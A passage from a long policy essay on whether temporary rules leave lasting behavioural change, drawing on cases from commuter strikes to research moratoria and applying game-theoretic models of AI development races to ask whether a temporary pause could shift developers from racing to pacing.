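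After the strike, commuters who had changed their route during it were 5.7 percentage points less likely than the others to make their usual journey on a given day. Larcom and colleagues also found that, among people who had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike, the share who had switched by 14 February was between 1.2 and 5.4 points higher for those affected, depending on the definition of "affected". According to a University of Cambridge summary of the research, the figure was about one in 20, and the time these people saved would eventually outweigh the time everyone had lost in the strike.

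The higher figures may be somewhat too high, because they count commuters as affected only if they changed their route during the strike, and those people may have been more willing to change anyway. When Larcom and colleagues instead defined the group by station closures, which commuters did not control, the first estimate fell from 5.7 points to 0.9. They thought this figure was too low, because it counts people who lost only a connecting station as unaffected. The records also end about a week after the strike, which is a short time for judging whether a change lasted.

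Larcom and colleagues argued that two days was too short to form a habit, and that many commuters kept trying different routes before settling on one. The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances more, which also suggests that people had lacked information. An equilibrium shift is very unlikely here, because commuters affect one another's choices mostly through crowding, if at all, and crowding makes a route worse as more people take it.

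The economist Michael Porter had similarly argued that strict environmental rules can push firms to find improvements they had overlooked. Many economists doubted this because it implies that firms had been missing easy profits. The strike shows that people can overlook a better option for a long time, even when they face the same choice every working day. It is weaker evidence about firms, which face competition and can pay people to look for savings.

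### Electricity in Brazil and home working in Australia

Most restrictions last long enough for people to do more than learn. In 2001, a drought left Brazil's hydroelectric reservoirs low, and the government rationed electricity for nine months. Costa and Gerard (2021), in *Hysteresis and the Welfare Effect of Corrective Policies*, estimated that the policy cut household electricity use by 23 per cent, and that half of this reduction lasted for at least twelve years. (Hysteresis is the failure of an effect to reverse when its cause does.)

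One household's electricity use hardly depends on its neighbours', so coordination probably explains little of the lasting change. Some families presumably bought more efficient appliances, and others found they could manage without a freezer. Light bulbs bought in 2001 would have burned out long before 2013, so if equipment was the main reason, households must have kept buying efficient replacements. That looks more like learning or habit than a single investment.

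COVID-19 lockdowns pushed people in Australia into working from home, a practice that depends more on what others do. All states had a lockdown of about six weeks in early 2020. Later, local outbreaks led to long lockdowns in Victoria, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, while the other states had only short ones. *A new equilibrium* (Ketter, Morris and Yu, 2025) compared office workers in the two groups, using a survey that had asked about home working since 2002. Before the pandemic, home working had followed almost the same path in both groups.

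The extra lockdowns raised the share of hours worked at home by 28 percentage points in 2020–21. In 2022–23, after the lockdowns had ended, the share was still 10 points higher than in the other states. The table gives the effect in each of the three places, again compared with the other states.

| | Extra days of lockdown | Effect in 2020–21 | Effect in 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 46 | 11.2 points | No lasting effect |
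| New South Wales | 90 | 24.1 points | 8.9 points |
| Victoria | 206 | 34.9 points | 12.3 points |

A short extra lockdown in the ACT had no lasting effect, while a little over a third of the initial effect persisted in both New South Wales and Victoria. One would expect this pattern if a lockdown had to pass some threshold to have a permanent effect. But three places are too few to establish that, and the ACT is small.

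The working pattern that lasted also differed from the one the lockdowns had imposed. Only 11 per cent of the rise in fully remote work remained, compared with 49 per cent of the rise in people doing at least some work at home. This resembles Cigno's result for child labour, in which a total ban unravels but people keep to an intermediate outcome if that is the equilibrium.

Ketter and colleagues describe the result as a new equilibrium, and it may well be one. There is less point in going to the office when colleagues stay at home, and an employer that insists on attendance may lose staff to rivals that don't. But they also found many signs of investment in home working. In the central business districts of the locked-down states, the share of office space that was empty more than tripled after 2019. Employers mentioned home working more often in job advertisements, workers who moved house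 moved further from the city centre, and people searched online for office chairs and monitors. Someone with a study and a ninety-minute commute has good reason to stay at home even if all her colleagues go back. The survey results stop in 2023, so they can't show what happens as leases end and people change jobs.

### Employers who no longer had to recruit

Hiring rules are closer to industry regulation. A 1965 US executive order required firms with sizeable federal contracts to make a good-faith effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. Firms often gained and lost contracts, so the duty was temporary for many of them. Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, used this turnover to study what happened when the duty began and ended, with data from 1978 to 2004. The main sample contained 36,030 workplaces that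 became subject to the duty during those years and later stopped being subject to it.

In the five years after a workplace first came under the duty, the black share of its employees rose by about 0.8 percentage points, from an average of roughly 14 per cent. In the five years after the duty ended, the share rose by another 0.8 points. The evidence is against the explanation that employers kept up their efforts in the hope of winning another contract. Former contractors were about as likely to win a future contract as firms that had never had one, and the effect lasted equally well whether or not they won one.

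An earlier study by Fidan Ana Kurtulus found a much smaller effect that vanished within about four years. Miller's explanation is that such studies compare current contractors with all other firms, including former contractors whose hiring the duty had already changed. A lasting effect on the former contractors would then make the rule look useless. Anyone who judges a temporary rule by comparing firms it still binds with firms it no longer binds could make the same mistake.

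Miller thought investment was part of the reason the effect lasted. To meet the duty, employers may have trained personnel specialists, designed job tests and built links with schools and employment agencies. Once they could judge applicants better, it was in their interest to keep doing so. Miller couldn't rule out other explanations, such as employers changing their beliefs about black workers or workers preferring colleagues of their own race.

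Miller also inferred that the racial composition of a firm's workforce must have multiple equilibria, since a temporary intervention had changed its course for so long. But persistence alone doesn't show this if the term means two stable outcomes under the same payoffs, because an employer that has paid to improve its recruiting faces different payoffs from before. Referrals would fit the idea better, because employees often recommend people they know, so the current make-up of a workforce can shape who joins it later. Even then, the two stable outcomes would exist within a single firm. The duty began and ended at different times for different firms, so these results can't come from a whole industry moving together. The general ban on racial discrimination in employment also stayed in force throughout, so employers were released only from an additional duty.

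Courts also imposed hiring plans on many American police departments after discrimination lawsuits, and later ended them. *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?* (Miller and Segal 2012; a different Miller) found that the plans raised black employment by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends, and that these gains did not erode in the fifteen years after the plans ended. But the black share stopped growing then, unlike at the federal contractors. Police officers often serve for twenty years or more, so some of the persistence may be the same people staying in their jobs.

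At universities, the gains depended on continuing the practice. Several American states banned affirmative action in admissions, starting in the 1990s. Long and Bateman's *Long-Run Changes in Underrepresentation After Affirmative Action Bans in Public Universities* reports lasting declines in the share of underrepresented minorities at those states' leading public universities, even though administrators tried other ways to prevent them. This doesn't conflict with the result for former contractors, because they were free to keep recruiting as they had under the rule, while the universities had to stop using affirmative action. But it shows that even after years of a practice, its gains may not last once it stops.

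### Elections after a quota

In Mumbai's local elections, a lottery reserves about a third of the seats for women, for one election at a time. Bhavnani (2009) compared seats that only women could contest in 1997 but that were open to everyone in 2002 with seats reserved in neither year. In 2002, women were about five times as likely to win in the formerly reserved seats. Because a lottery chose which seats to reserve, the two groups should have been alike in other respects, which makes this one of the best-designed studies of a lifted rule.

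Bhavnani found tentative evidence that quotas work partly by bringing new women into politics. A woman who has won once has experience, a local reputation and perhaps a party that now believes she can win. The quota has then created a small group of politicians with an interest in standing again. The effect may not last once those women retire, and Bhavnani's comparison covers only the next election.

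Quotas for Scheduled Castes, the groups that Indian society once treated as untouchable, do not seem to have had a similar effect. After the quotas ended, Scheduled Caste candidates did little better in the formerly reserved seats than elsewhere. This may be because parties could find plenty of capable women once they looked, whereas many voters and parties still preferred not to back a Scheduled Caste candidate when they had an alternative. If so, a quota can correct mistaken beliefs about candidates' chances more easily than it can change voters' and parties' preferences.

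### Helmets and late parents

American motorcycle-helmet laws show that a temporary rule may leave little behind even if it lasts a decade. In 1966, Congress tied some federal highway money to state helmet laws, and by 1975 almost every state required all riders to wear helmets. Congress dropped the condition in 1976, and within a few years about half the states had repealed or weakened their laws.

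Many motorcyclists stopped wearing helmets when their states stopped requiring them. Arkansas had required helmets for thirty years when it exempted riders aged 21 and over in 1997. The federal road-safety agency reported that helmet use there fell from 97 to 52 per cent. In Texas, which changed its law the same year, it fell from 97 to 66 per cent. About half of riders typically wear helmets in states that don't require everyone to, so thirty years of near-universal use in Arkansas seems to have had almost no lasting effect.

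This is some evidence against the idea that habit or investment will preserve a practice. Riders in Arkansas had worn helmets for years and already owned them. But a helmet is just as hot and uncomfortable once you own it, whereas a commuter who has found a faster route saves time every day. Riders also have little reason to care how many others wear helmets, unlike Schelling's hockey players.

A temporary penalty can also do lasting harm. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six centres introduced a small fine for parents who were more than ten minutes late to collect their children. Late arrivals at these centres rose steadily and roughly doubled. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but lateness stayed at the higher level for the remaining four weeks of the study. Lateness hardly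 changed at the four centres that had no fine.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggested two explanations, one based on learning and the other on a change in values. Parents may have been unsure what the centre would do about repeated lateness, and learned from the fine that it would do little. Or they may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned her extra time into something they could buy, and removing the fine did not bring back the guilt. Both effects worked against the purpose of the rule. The risk seems greatest where people already show some restraint for moral reasons and the penalty is small enough to look like a fee.

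### Two moratoria in biology

Research moratoria are closer to AI, because they involve risky technology and scientists who compete to be first. In July 1974, a committee of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. No law required researchers to stop, but as far as is known they complied.

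The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, but they continued to hold back the most dangerous ones. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines that laboratories had to follow to receive its funding, and local biosafety committees checked their work. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in the late 1970s, as researchers gained experience and found the dangers smaller than they had feared.

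The moratorium is good evidence that scientists can hold back voluntarily for a few months, at least in a small field where most of them know one another and expect the pause to end soon. But the restraint that followed relied on funding conditions and committees. Even with these in place, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene in 1977, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. Private companies generally said they would follow the NIH guidelines, which did not bind them. That looks more like a norm, but Congress was considering legislation at the time and some cities had passed their own rules.

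The second case concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. In January 2012, leading influenza researchers voluntarily paused such experiments on bird flu, and ended the pause a year later. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding work that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or transmissible in mammals. This halted 21 projects, though the NIH later let ten of them continue. The ban was partial because it did not bind laboratories that relied on private or foreign money.

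The government lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review process for research on enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic. By early 2019, news reports had revealed that officials had approved two influenza projects similar to those that started the controversy. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a new policy. More than a decade after the first pause, the government evidently did not expect researchers to hold back on their own.

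Supporters of both moratoriums mostly wanted time to assess the risks and design oversight, and they got it, so it would be unfair to call either one a failed attempt to create a lasting norm. Many of the researchers thought the paused experiments were valuable and meant to resume them once they had permission. Oversight replaced each moratorium when it was lifted, so neither case can show whether restraint would have survived without it. Both cases do show that a pause can lead to standing institutions, which is the fourth route. Those institutions then have to keep working, much like the inspectors in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

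### Why some effects lasted

The length of a rule explains surprisingly little about these cases. Some commuters changed their routes after two days of disruption, while thirty years of compulsory helmets had almost no lasting effect. It seems to matter more whether the new conduct is still burdensome once people have adopted it. For the commuters, the hard part was finding a better route, and employers had already paid to improve their recruiting. But a motorcyclist has to put up with the discomfort of a helmet on every ride, and a virologist who gives up a promising experiment goes without the result for as long as she holds back. Length probably matters when people need time to invest, which may be why the ACT's shorter lockdowns had no lasting effect.

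So a government can have good reason to try a temporary rule even if it doubts that a second equilibrium exists. It would need evidence that the rule will make safe conduct cheaper or show firms that it already is. It should also consider whether a subsidy or a public trial could do this with less disruption, since neither learning nor investment requires all firms to change at the same time.

Hardly any of these studies can isolate an equilibrium shift, partly because of their design. They measure a rule's effect by comparing people it affected with similar people it didn't, often in the same city or industry. That works well for learning and investment but, as with the American child-labour laws, it can miss a shift that changes how both groups behave.

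The Australian study partly avoids this by comparing whole states, but it can't separate the influence of colleagues from that of empty offices and long commutes. Newcomers might help with this. A worker who takes her first office job in Melbourne after the lockdowns has no routine of working at home and hasn't yet bought a desk for it. If she works at home as much as similar colleagues who were there during the lockdowns, her own habits and investments can't explain it. Her colleagues' conduct might, but so might her employer having given up half its office space.

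## Whether AI development races have more than one stable outcome

A frontier AI developer whose rivals are racing (developing capabilities at full speed) probably does best to race too. This is true in both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game, so it can't show which game the industry is in. The games differ in what a developer would do if its rivals were pacing (holding capabilities to the speed at which safety work advances). In a prisoner's dilemma, it would still prefer to race, so there is no second equilibrium for a temporary rule to reach. Nobody has seen the whole industry pace for long enough to find out what developers would do, so the dispute rests on formal models and a few experiments.

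### A race against a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose, at every moment, a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. The safety threshold, the highest capability people know how to handle, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, so a racing firm's capability grows faster than the threshold. A disaster can strike only while the frontier is above the threshold, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters strike) may grow with the gap between them. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

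Until then, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Both firms discount the future at rate r. Suppose they are level and exactly at the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) without risk, and each firm is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current profit. If both race under a constant hazard λ, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β but could end at any time, and each firm is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) times its current profit. Pacing is worth more when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β). Below that level, pacing cannot last, because a firm that races can secure at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does.

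A second cutoff comes from a firm that is slightly ahead of a rival who will race regardless. By slowing to the threshold, the leader removes the danger until the rival catches up. But it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, and the rival doesn't slow down in return. This is worth doing only if λ is above (1 − g)α. When the hazard varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. They find three regions:

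- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

The middle region is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. A firm that slows down alone bears the full loss from doing so, but when both slow down, each recovers part of that loss because the other's progress is slower too.

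As an example, let α be 0.2, β 0.1, r 0.3 and g 0.5, with time measured in years. Fudenberg and Koh use these proportions in one illustration, but the yearly scale and the constant hazards are invented. The cutoffs are then 5 and 10 per cent a year. The table gives values in years of current profit, and its last column concerns hidden capabilities.

| Yearly hazard | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibria | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
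|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.3 | 4.0 | Racing | None |
| 6% | 3.8 | 4.0 | Both | 0.9 years |
| 8% | 3.6 | 4.0 | Both | 3.5 years |
| 12% | 3.1 | 4.0 | Pacing | Any |

In the first row, both firms prefer racing to pacing, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The public may not share that preference, but Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own profits. In the next two rows, the firms face something like a stag hunt. Even there, a firm that slows down alone may lose little. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustration, a leader that paces until its rival catches up and then races again gets only about 1.5 per cent less than one that races throughout.

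Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety work moves almost as fast as a racing firm.

### When rivals can't see each other's work

AI companies usually have more capable systems internally than they sell. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it, at which point its rival can see it. A firm that secretly races gains a lead during the lag and keeps it even if the rival then starts to race. In the middle region, pacing can therefore hold only if the lag is short enough, but joint racing is an equilibrium at any lag.

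With a hazard of 6 per cent and a lag of two years, both firms would prefer to pace together, but each would do better still by secretly racing, as in a prisoner's dilemma. With a lag of six months and the same profits and hazard, they could sustain pacing. So which game AI developers are playing may depend on how much they can see of each other's work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

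A shorter lag also makes pacing safer. Suppose the hazard is 8 per cent, the lag is one year, and a pacing firm starts to race as soon as it sees its rival racing. A firm that paces while its rival races loses about 0.30 years of profit compared with racing from the start. Racing against a rival that would have paced loses it about 0.27 years, so racing is slightly safer. Pacing is safer if the lag is below about eleven months, although it can remain stable with a lag of up to three and a half years.

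### What a temporary pause would do

Fudenberg and Koh do not analyse a government-imposed pause, but their model supports an inference about one. During a pause the safety threshold keeps rising, so safety work catches up with existing systems. When the pause ends, the firms face the same potential profits and the same hazard above the threshold as before. At 3 per cent they race again. At 6 or 8 per cent both equilibria remain possible, and the pause alone does not ensure pacing, because a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Parents in Basu and Van's labour market could decide by looking at the new wage, but a firm that sees that safety has caught up still has to guess what its rival will do.

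A pause could still be necessary. Fudenberg and Koh show that even firms following the pacing strategy will race if safety is too far behind, because while they wait they forgo growth and their existing systems remain dangerous. With a hazard of 8 per cent, level firms in the example would wait at most about a year. If safety work needs three years to catch up, they will race even if they trust each other completely. A compulsory pause of a little over two years would bring the remaining wait below a year, and firms that trusted each other would finish it voluntarily. At 12 per cent, where permanent racing is not an equilibrium, a long enough pause might be all that was needed.

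This depends on safety work continuing at the same speed during the pause. Fudenberg and Koh assume that nothing the firms do can change that speed. If researchers need new frontier systems to learn how to make them safe, the threshold would rise more slowly and the pause would have to be longer. The model also has only two firms, and they agree about the danger. If one firm put the hazard at 3 per cent and the other at 8, the first would race and the second could do little about it. With many developers, the one least worried about disaster might determine what the others do.

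### How the level of risk changes the game

Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts began another line of work in 2019 with a model published as *To Regulate or Not* (2020). In their evolutionary models, firms copy strategies that have been doing well instead of working out the best one. In each round, a firm either develops its technology safely or moves faster and risks losing everything. They found that unsafe development could spread even where everyone would be better off if all firms developed safely. But this was not true of every race, so they warned against regulating all of them.

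*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) works out when both outcomes are stable in a newer version of the race. Two companies race for at least five rounds, after which each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last. A safe choice advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe choices also pay more in each round, whatever the rival does. The company ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, which the two share if they tie. But a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this is a maximum risk, p, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe.

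Suppose each company must be either always safe or always unsafe. Over an average race of nine rounds, two safe companies can expect a payoff of 59 each, and two unsafe companies 68(1 − p) each. If only one is unsafe, it can expect 121.6(1 − p) and the safe one 5.4. A company therefore does best to match a safe rival when p is at least 0.515, and to match an unsafe rival when p is at most 0.921. Between these values, it is stable for both companies to be safe and also for both to be unsafe.

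| Maximum risk (p) | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Unsafe |
| 0.3 | 59 | 85.1 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Unsafe |
| 0.6 | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Both |
| 0.9 | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Both |
| 0.95 | 59 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 5.4 | Safe |

At a maximum risk of 0.1, two unsafe companies do slightly better than two safe ones. At 0.3 the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and at 0.6 in a stag hunt. At 0.6, a company that doesn't know which kind of rival it will meet does better on average by being safe only if the chance of a safe rival is above 68 per cent. At 0.9 this tipping threshold falls to 3 per cent. So people who agree on the rules of the race could still disagree about which game it is if they disagree about the risk.

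The range in which both outcomes are stable depends on companies being unable to react to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han also allowed two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. With these strategies added, always being safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels they studied (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9), because a rival can be unsafe once, stay half a step ahead, and win with little risk. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 0.6, the rival's expected payoff would be about 103 instead of 59. At 0.1 and 0.6, the only equilibria are unsafe. At 0.9, the only equilibrium has both companies start safe and copy each other, so they stay safe throughout. None of the three levels has both a safe and an unsafe equilibrium, so the larger game gives much less support for a temporary rule.

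Two features of the game help produce this result. First, a lead of half a step is enough to win the whole prize, which seems too extreme for companies selling similar products. Second, the setback hurts only the winner, so when the risk is high a company does well to let a reckless rival finish first. Staying behind would not protect a company from a disaster that ended everyone's profits, like the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

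### What people and language models did

Fernández Domingos and Han also had pairs of people play the race online for money, with the maximum risk set at 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The researchers had predicted that participants would be safer at 0.9 than at 0.6, and that their general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round onwards, participants made the unsafe choice 64 per cent of the time at 0.1 and about 56 per cent at both 0.6 and 0.9.

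The result at 0.9 is surprising, because two players who always chose the safe option could expect 59 each, while two who always chose the unsafe option could expect 6.8 each. Many participants may not have worked this out. An evolutionary model in which companies respond strongly to payoffs predicts almost no unsafe choices at 0.9. In the version that best fitted the experiment, players responded only weakly to payoffs and often changed strategy at random.

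After finding no support for their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that a participant had roughly twice the odds of acting unsafely if the rival had just done so. In their pre-planned analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the estimate was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both people were inclined to act unsafely anyway.

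The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafely, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Among participants who had just chosen unsafely themselves, the estimates suggest that those who were behind were less likely to do so again.

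Even clear evidence of copying would not show which game people were playing. When a rival turns unsafe, a player in a coordination game follows because being unsafe is now the best choice, while a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may follow to punish the rival. A more useful experiment would require everyone to be safe for several rounds, then lift the requirement and record what players did at different levels of risk.

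Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people made the unsafe choice 56 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. The rate was lower for GPT-5-nano (17 per cent), Claude Sonnet 5 (22 per cent) and Claude Opus 5 (33 per cent), and higher for three Gemini models (73 to 83 per cent). People's play varied widely and GPT-5.4-nano's was also varied, but each of the other models tended to play in a few similar ways.

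Some of this may reflect confusion about the game. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent. In another test, its choices depended on which arbitrary letter stood for the safe option. They did not give the larger models the same full test. The results are little evidence of how AI companies behave, but they do show that observed choices can be a poor guide to the incentives behind them, since players facing identical payoffs made unsafe choices anywhere from 17 to 83 per cent of the time.

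### Models in which racing returns

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a less hopeful result for temporary rules. In the paper, several labs race through a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake.

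Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Under a rule that applies to all labs, the reduction only has to make up for what is lost by waiting, which is 0.25 per cent a month. (The percentages refer to cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period.) A lab racing against two others counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which triples the required reduction to 0.75 per cent. Arriving sooner also improves its chance of winning the prize, which adds another 7.5 percentage points. So it will accept a month of delay only if that reduces the danger by about 8.3 per cent, 33 times as much as under the rule for all labs.

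| Three labs | Share of computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but a head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Choosing separately, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

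These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the value of a head start so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The share of the danger that comes from the contest for the prize is also uncertain. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but the contest accounts for only 39 per cent if each lab already counts all the danger it adds.

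Gan points out that a voluntary pledge to follow the common pace would not hold, since each lab would gain by speeding up. This seems to imply that a temporary rule would not leave a lasting norm either. In the main version of the model, the benefit of a month's delay rises steadily with the research share, so it equals 8.3 per cent at only one share, 50 per cent. The labs would return to that share when the rule ended.

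That conclusion partly reflects how Gan set up the choice. Each lab picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so it can't slow down only if others do, or speed up when it sees another racing. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can do both, which is how they sustain pacing in the middle region. Gan's result is therefore most relevant to labs that can't observe each other or can't change course quickly.

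Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. If so, a rule that lasted 69 months could succeed without leaving a norm behind, because there would be no danger left for a norm to prevent. Whether restraint would survive repeal matters much more if a government wants to lift the rule while AI development is still dangerous.

### Dasdan's argument that racing always wins

Dasdan (2025) most directly denies that a second equilibrium exists, in the working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*. Dasdan argues that a developer can gain a decisive lead by accelerating if its rivals hold back, and must accelerate to avoid becoming obsolete if they don't. That would make the race a prisoner's dilemma, with universal acceleration as the only equilibrium. If Dasdan is right, a temporary rule could delay the race but could not move developers to a different equilibrium.

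Dasdan makes this argument for AI without calculating the payoffs. It is plausible, as Dasdan argues, that network effects, better data and concentrated talent could give an AI company a large lead. But Dasdan considers disaster only when explaining why everyone loses from a race, not when explaining why a developer would accelerate while its rivals hold back. In the race, the danger is so great that even winning has a negative expected value. If the same were true for a developer accelerating alone, it would do better to hold back with the others, and accelerating would no longer be its best choice whatever its rivals do.

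Both claims can be true if the danger is moderate, or if racing alone is much safer than racing alongside others. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game with two fixed strategies, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the maximum risk is between about 0.13 and 0.515. Dasdan would need to show that AI falls in a range like this one. Assuming a worse disaster does not help the argument, because beyond some point the dilemma becomes a coordination game.

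Dasdan's stronger point is his doubt that anyone could verify an agreement to slow down, since developers write software and can train models in secret. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports this worry when the hazard is moderate and the lag is long. Dasdan also cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This shows how quickly rivals can escalate, but AI developers have a reason to hold back because they risk a shared disaster, and neither side in the war faced that risk from building more drones.

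### What one would have to measure

The models disagree mainly because they assume different values for a few quantities, some of which researchers could estimate. One is how much a developer gains from being ahead. In Gan's scenario, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival to the prize by 2.5, and making the head start matter half as much cuts the racing share of research from 50 to 8 per cent. Researchers could look at how many customers and how much revenue developers gained when they led by a few months, and how much of each they kept after rivals caught up. They would need to estimate the gain from a developer's own progress (α) separately from the loss caused by a rival's progress (β), because β determines how wide the middle region is.

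The hazard is harder to estimate, and developers' behaviour depends more on what they believe about it than on its true level. In the example with cutoffs of 5 and 10 per cent a year, a developer that puts the hazard at 3 per cent will race even if the true figure is 12. Surveys of the people who decide how fast a company moves would therefore be more useful than surveys of AI researchers in general. Respondents should be asked how much hazard their company would add by racing while its rivals hold back, because a high estimate for the whole industry is consistent with both kinds of game.

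How attractive pacing is and how long a pause would have to last also depend on whether safety work can keep up without new frontier systems to study. Researchers could get some idea of whether it can by checking how many recent safety advances used only models that were already a year or two old.

The lag before rivals notice a change of pace is probably the easiest quantity to measure, since companies know when they finished training a system and when they released it. It is also the easiest for a government to change. In the example with a 6 per cent hazard, cutting the lag from two years to six months would allow pacing to become an equilibrium, even if AI remained just as dangerous and developers gained just as much from being first.

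## How competition between AI developers differs from a labour market

After a successful child-labour ban, higher adult wages keep children at home, so an employer who wanted to hire them again would find none. If AI developers stop a practice, nothing guarantees a similar change that would give each of them a reason not to resume it. Their incentive to resume could easily grow instead, because a developer that resumes while all the others hold back has the market for more capable systems to itself. This difference probably weakens the case for a temporary rule more than any other.

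In Gan's model of racing labs, the link between one lab's restraint and another's can be weak. When one lab slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the commercial prize for leadership is large compared with what a lab is worth without it. The prize must be more than three times that value with three labs, and more than fifteen times with five. If it is below that threshold, the others speed up.

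A big change by one lab has some effect. When one of the three labs in Gan's main scenario almost stops its research, the other two cut research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, perhaps because each now has one serious rival instead of two. But the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 57 per cent. It would fall to 6 per cent if all three slowed down as much.

Other changes might keep a practice from returning after a temporary rule ends, as higher adult wages do for child labour. Researchers might come to refuse to work on the practice, leaving a developer that wanted to resume it in much the same position as an employer who can't find children to hire. Customers might also care more about safety once they had got used to it. But neither change is as predictable as the rise in adult wages.

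### A prize for breaking ranks

A small change to the base example shows how much this matters. Let g be the prize for taking risks while rivals hold back, so that the payoff from risky conduct is 3 + (1 + g)x instead of 3 + x. (Fudenberg and Koh use g for something else, the speed of safety progress.) The formula multiplies the prize by x because a firm gains a lead only over rivals that hold back.

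This is the earlier calculation of how much a risky firm gains from its rivals' care, with 1 + g in place of b. A firm that takes risks while all the others are safe earns 4 + g, so all-safe stops being an equilibrium once g exceeds 2. When g is below 2, the tipping threshold is 3/(5 − g).

A government cannot infer the size of the prize, g, from what firms earn when they are all racing or under a complete ban, because every firm earns 3 in the first case and 6 in the second, whatever the value of g. A government that paused AI development would therefore have no number to watch that is comparable to adult wages under a child labour ban.

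### What sets the size of the prize

Revenue is the most visible part of what AI developers compete for. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding and tasks done by AI agents have taken Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. A developer with a clearly better system could hope to win much of this kind of business, though it might not keep it for long if customers switch easily. A shortage of chips may also limit what it could win. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. If so, a developer that departed from an industry norm couldn't serve all of its rivals' customers, although it could charge its own more.

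A second part of the prize is that a small lead can grow, because AI systems help to build their successors. An employer who hires children gains no comparable advantage over its competitors. Gan assumes that, for the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the beginning. A lab at full speed then needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the range of capabilities and 3 months to cover the second. If two labs follow this path three months apart, the leader finishes when the other is halfway.

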